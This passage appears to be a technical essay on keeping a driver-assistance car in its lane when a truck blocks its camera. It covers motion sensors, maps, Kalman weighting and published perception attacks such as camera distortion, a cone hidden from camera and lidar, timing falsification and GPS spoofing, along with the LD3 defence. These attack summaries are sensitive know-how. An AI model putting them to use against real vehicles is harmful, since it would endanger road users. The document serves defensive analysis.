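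*Cyclops* also shows how a trailer can mislead a simple front-camera system. Three 1/14-scale trucks drove in a line at about 1 m/s, and the gap shrank to 0.6 m, equivalent to 8.4 m at full size. The rear of the white trailer ahead entered the part of the image that the software searched for lane lines, and the last truck left its lane. When the software used the gap measured by lidar to exclude the trailer from the search area, the truck stayed in its lane, even though the lidar did not measure the lane itself. The camera's view was equally restricted both times, so false lines from the trailer caused the failure, rather than a lack of visible paint.

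Lee and colleagues propose that if the camera fails completely, the truck should use lidar to follow the centre of the trailer ahead while slowing to a stop. This makes sense in a convoy whose lead driver is cooperating, but in a blocked-view attack the attacker controls the vehicle ahead, so following it would let the attacker steer the truck.

### Carrying the car through three seconds

Wheel-speed sensors and a gyroscope measure how the car has moved, and a truck cannot block them. They don't detect anything about the road ahead, so they are useful only when combined with a stored view or a map.

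Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle of its lane when a truck cuts in and blocks the camera's view for 3 s. The last clear view showed 100 m of road, 30 m straight and then a left-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 m. The car covers 90 m during the blockage and needs another 9 m of look-ahead, so the 100 m of stored road is just long enough.

At each time step, the software multiplies the wheel speed by the step's duration to get the distance travelled, and the gyroscope's turning rate by the same duration to get the change in heading. It then shifts the stored lane points to account for this movement, as described for the lane map, and steers by them as though the camera had just seen them. By the end of the blockage, the car should have turned 3.4 degrees and be 1.8 m to the left of where it would be if it had driven straight.

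How close it gets depends on five errors:

| Source of error | Size | Sideways error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 0.5% | 0.02 m |
| Constant gyroscope error | 0.1 degrees per second | 0.24 m |
| Car's heading in the last clear view | 0.1 degrees | 0.16 m |
| Car's lane position in the last clear view | 0.2 m | 0.20 m |
| Curvature of the stored bend | 10% | 0.18 m |

The distance figure comes from a driverless racing car. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) reports a typical speed error of 0.14 m/s without the car's dedicated ground-speed sensor. The position calculated from the estimated speed was within 1.5 m of the GPS position over a 310 m track, a drift of less than 0.5 per cent. An ordinary car with worn tyres may do worse, but even a 2 per cent error would move it only 7 cm sideways in this example.

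The lane-position figure comes from tests of openpilot's lane detector on recorded drives. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) used the detector to check a car's position. The paper's extended version gives average errors of 0.20 and 0.29 m on two motorway recordings. The other three sizes in the table are assumptions for illustration.

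If the errors are independent, they typically combine to about 0.4 m, the square root of the sum of their squares, which keeps the car well inside its 0.9 m margin. If they are all in the same direction, they add up to 0.8 m, and the car would drift over the line before a correction took effect. Driving straight on would have put the car 1.8 m off course.

The gyroscope is the best sensor to improve first. Its reading should be zero whenever the car is stationary, so the software can measure the constant error at every stop and subtract it. Reducing the error to 0.02 degrees per second would cut its share from 0.24 to 0.05 m. *Wheel-INS* (2019) instead mounts the motion sensor on a wheel, whose rotation makes the estimate much less sensitive to a constant gyroscope error. A better distance sensor would reduce the error by at most 2 cm here.

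### When the camera never saw the bend

Now suppose the last clear view showed only 40 m of road, including the first 10 m of the bend. After 1.3 s, the car reaches the end of the stored lane. The motion sensors still accurately measure where the car has been, but the software has to extrapolate where the road goes. If the car continues straight, it is 1.25 m off course by the end of the blockage, even with perfect sensors.

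A detailed map fills this gap, because it contains the shape of the bend whether or not the camera saw it. Steering by a position on the map requires that position to be accurate to a few centimetres or decimetres. But if the car takes only the curvature from the map and gets its lane position from the last clear view and its motion sensors, its position on the map can be much less accurate. An error of 3 m along the road makes the car start turning 3 m too early or too late, which puts it only 0.18 m off course 60 m into the bend. An error of 10 m puts it about 0.6 m off course at the same point. A 3 m error across the road would put the car in the next lane if it steered by its map position.

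The map can also be out of date. At roadworks, temporary lines may shift traffic several metres from the mapped lane. The software can compare the map with the camera's view while the road is still visible, and rely on the map less if they don't match. A match doesn't guarantee that the hidden stretch is unchanged, so the system should still slow the car and warn the driver.

Messages from other vehicles or roadside transmitters could provide information about recent changes that the map lacks. *Integrating Inter-vehicular Communication, Vehicle Localization, and a Digital Map* (2019) combines the three sources named in its title to keep cruise control working when a vehicle loses track of the one ahead, but its small test robots still needed a forward-facing camera to stay in their lane.

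The truck has an unobstructed view and would be the ideal sender, but in an attack it is the least trustworthy one. A digital signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that its contents are true. The receiving car should therefore check a reported bend against its map or a second sender before steering by it.

### How to weight a blocked camera

Even a correct map won't keep the car in its lane if the software still gives the camera too much weight. Suppose the camera network reads the hidden bend as a straight road, with a curvature of 0, while the map gives the true value of 0.001 per metre. A fixed average that gives the camera 70 per cent of the weight yields

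0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 0.001 = 0.0003

The map reduces the steering error to 70 per cent of the camera's error, but this is still unsafe because the car is 1.26 m off course after 2 s in the bend.

A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining sensors, weights each source by its uncertainty σ. For a single combination of camera (c) and map (m), this gives

κ̂ = (κ_c/σ_c² + κ_m/σ_m²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_m²)

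If the camera's estimated uncertainty is 0.0001 per metre and the map's is 0.0002, the camera gets 80 per cent of the weight, and the result is worse than with the fixed average. If the software raises the camera's uncertainty to 0.002 when it detects the blockage, the camera's weight falls to 1 per cent and the car is only 2 cm off course after 2 s. A separate blockage check has to trigger this increase, because the network may assign high confidence to a false straight road.

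**Ignoring the camera** sets its weight to zero. A filter can do this automatically by rejecting any measurement too far from its prediction, but this test alone won't catch a long blockage. On the racing car described in *AMZ Driverless* (2019), a statistical test of this kind rejected only short-lived sensor failures, and the team needed a second test, for drift, to discard a sensor that stayed wrong. Ignoring the camera also discards the nearest lane lines, which a truck usually doesn't block.

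**Keeping the last estimate** works if the software stores the shape of the road, shifts it as the car moves, and does not feed the old estimate back into the filter as if it were new. At 5 frames per second, feeding it back during a 3 s blockage would count one old view 15 times. The filter would treat the repeats as independent evidence and understate that view's uncertainty by a factor of nearly four.

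When a truck blocks only part of the camera's view, it is best to handle each type of measurement differently. The software can keep using the car's position relative to the nearest lines, retain the stored shape of the road with an uncertainty that grows with distance, and ignore any new estimate of the road beyond the truck.

### Attacks that got past several sensors

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, found the weighting problem in openpilot's speed control. Their attack altered the camera image inside the software so that the vehicle ahead seemed further away. On a parked car, it added an average of 16.2 m to the estimated distance. In the CARLA simulator, combining the camera with a working radar reduced the error but did not prevent collisions.

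Zhou and colleagues offer two likely reasons. A weighted sum keeps part of any camera error. Kalman filters are designed for errors that average out to zero, so a steady error can get through if it is small enough. In their simulations, distance errors above 10 m triggered sudden acceleration. If the camera had 70 per cent of the weight, a 16.2 m camera error would still leave an error of 11.3 m after averaging with a perfect radar.

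That study attacked one sensor, but an earlier one hid an object from two at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption that at least one sensor will always be right. They reshaped a traffic cone so that neither the camera nor the lidar software detected it, though it still looked like a slightly worn cone. Changing the shape altered both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections, whereas changing the colour would have affected only the camera.

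The attack succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases across three types of object. In 100 simulated runs at 30 km/h, a car using Baidu's Apollo driving software hit the altered cone every time and never hit a normal one. The researchers also 3D-printed the object, and a lidar on a real vehicle missed it in 107 of 108 frames. They did not test a complete self-driving car on a road. The software they attacked combined its sensors by fixed rules, so the result may not apply to systems that learn how to combine them.

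If two sensors each miss an object 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both miss it only once in 10,000 cases. A designer can't rely on that calculation when one cause affects both sensors, as the cone does. A truck is a much simpler common cause, because it blocks every sensor behind it that needs the same line of sight. Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars in different positions, and possibly radar. This would make their attack harder but not impossible.

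Sensors can also disagree because their data come from different moments. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu. It falsifies the timing of camera images and lidar scans without changing their contents, so the software combines a current image with an old scan.

In one object detector, delaying the lidar by a single frame cut the detection score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, a fall of 88.5 per cent, while delaying the camera made almost no difference. A program that tracks cars from frame to frame depended more on the camera, and delaying the camera by three frames cut its accuracy by 73 per cent. Both programs still depended on their main sensor despite having a second one.

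In a simulator, Shahriar and colleagues replayed lidar scans to a car, which caused it to hit an oncoming truck and to brake for a vehicle that had already passed. The replayed scans also disturbed the car's estimate of its own position enough for it to leave its lane. They did not test a real vehicle. Their attack also requires access to the car's internal network, which a blocked-view attacker doesn't need.

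A short delay should affect a stored lane much less than a moving object. If a car travelling at 30 m/s starts turning 0.1 s late into a bend with a 1,000 m radius, its heading is off by less than 0.2 degrees. But the car left its lane in the simulator because of the position estimate, so a system that steers by a map also needs protection against false timing. The researchers suggest cryptographically signing the time of each measurement and using wheel speed and motion sensors as checks. They also recommend that the car slow down when confidence is low.

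### Using lane lines to catch a false position

A map adds a weakness, because an attacker can falsify the car's position on it. Fake GPS signals can shift the estimated position sideways by as much as 10 m, even in systems that also use lidar and motion sensors. LD3, the defence by Shen and colleagues, uses the camera to detect this. It calculates the car's distance from the lane centre from both the map position and the visible lane lines, then keeps a running sum of the disagreement, like the one described earlier for camera frames.

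LD3 detected the attack in all 562 attack recordings and raised no false alarms in normal driving. On average, the car had deviated by less than 0.5 m when LD3 detected the attack. LD3 then stops the car in its lane, using both sources but giving less weight to the one that shows larger deviations from the lane centre. Four of the 562 cars touched a lane line while stopping, but all 562 stopped inside their lane. On one set of motorway recordings, braking without this weighting left more than 75 per cent of the cars beyond the attacker's target of 1.9 m.

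The researchers also tested a full-sized vehicle at 2 and 4 m/s in a parking lot. With the defence, its maximum deviation averaged 0.27 and 0.36 m, compared with more than 2 m without it. The lane lines came from the map and the vehicle's true position rather than from a camera, so the test confirmed the stopping method but not the camera's part in the check.

LD3 shows that a camera and a map can check each other, but a truck weakens the check by hiding lane lines. The comparison can continue if the nearest lines stay visible. If the truck hides them all, LD3 would have to pause, as it does where the map shows no lane markings, and an attacker who also faked the GPS signal could then shift the car's estimated position unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that a simultaneous attack on both sources could defeat LD3.

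LD3's weighting rule also needs changing for a blocked view. If the camera system detects a bend as straight road, it may show the car as centred while a correct map position shows a growing deviation. The rule would then reduce the weight of the map. LD3's threshold is also high for this purpose, since a deviation of up to 0.7 m can go undetected. A car that drives straight on at 30 m/s in a bend of 1,000 m radius is that far off course after about 1.2 s. Comparing the road curvature from the camera with that from the map would reveal the mismatch earlier.

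### Cost and shared failures

How much an extra sensor helps against this attack depends on whether the truck can block it as well as the front camera. The costs below are rough estimates and depend on what the car already has.

| Source | What can make it fail | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed and gyroscope | The stored view runs out or was wrong | Very low |
| Side and rear cameras | Worn paint, snow, darkness | Low if the car has parking cameras |
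| Front cameras in the mirrors | The same truck at some positions, glare, rain | Moderate |
| Radar | No barrier, or the same truck | Low if the car has radar |
| Lidar beside the front camera | The same truck | High |
| Map and positioning | Roadworks, false GPS signals | Surveys and regular updates |
| Messages | False contents, no equipped sender | Equipment outside the car |

Zhou and colleagues consider lidar too expensive for Level 2 cars, and it would add little behind a truck if mounted in the same place as the camera. Many owners already have radar. Of the ten openpilot-compatible cars the researchers checked, seven use both radar and a camera for emergency braking. However, their attack succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time when emergency braking shared the falsified camera data, compared with 48.7 per cent when it had its own camera.

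For openpilot, motion sensors are the obvious first addition, because comma's device already contains a gyroscope and the car measures its own wheel speed. Using them would keep a stored view usable for longer and require little beyond new software and testing. Side cameras would then limit the drift in the car's estimated position, and map curvature would cover bends that the front camera never saw. Without a map, a car behind a truck still has to slow down when it reaches the end of the road it has stored, however many sensors it has.
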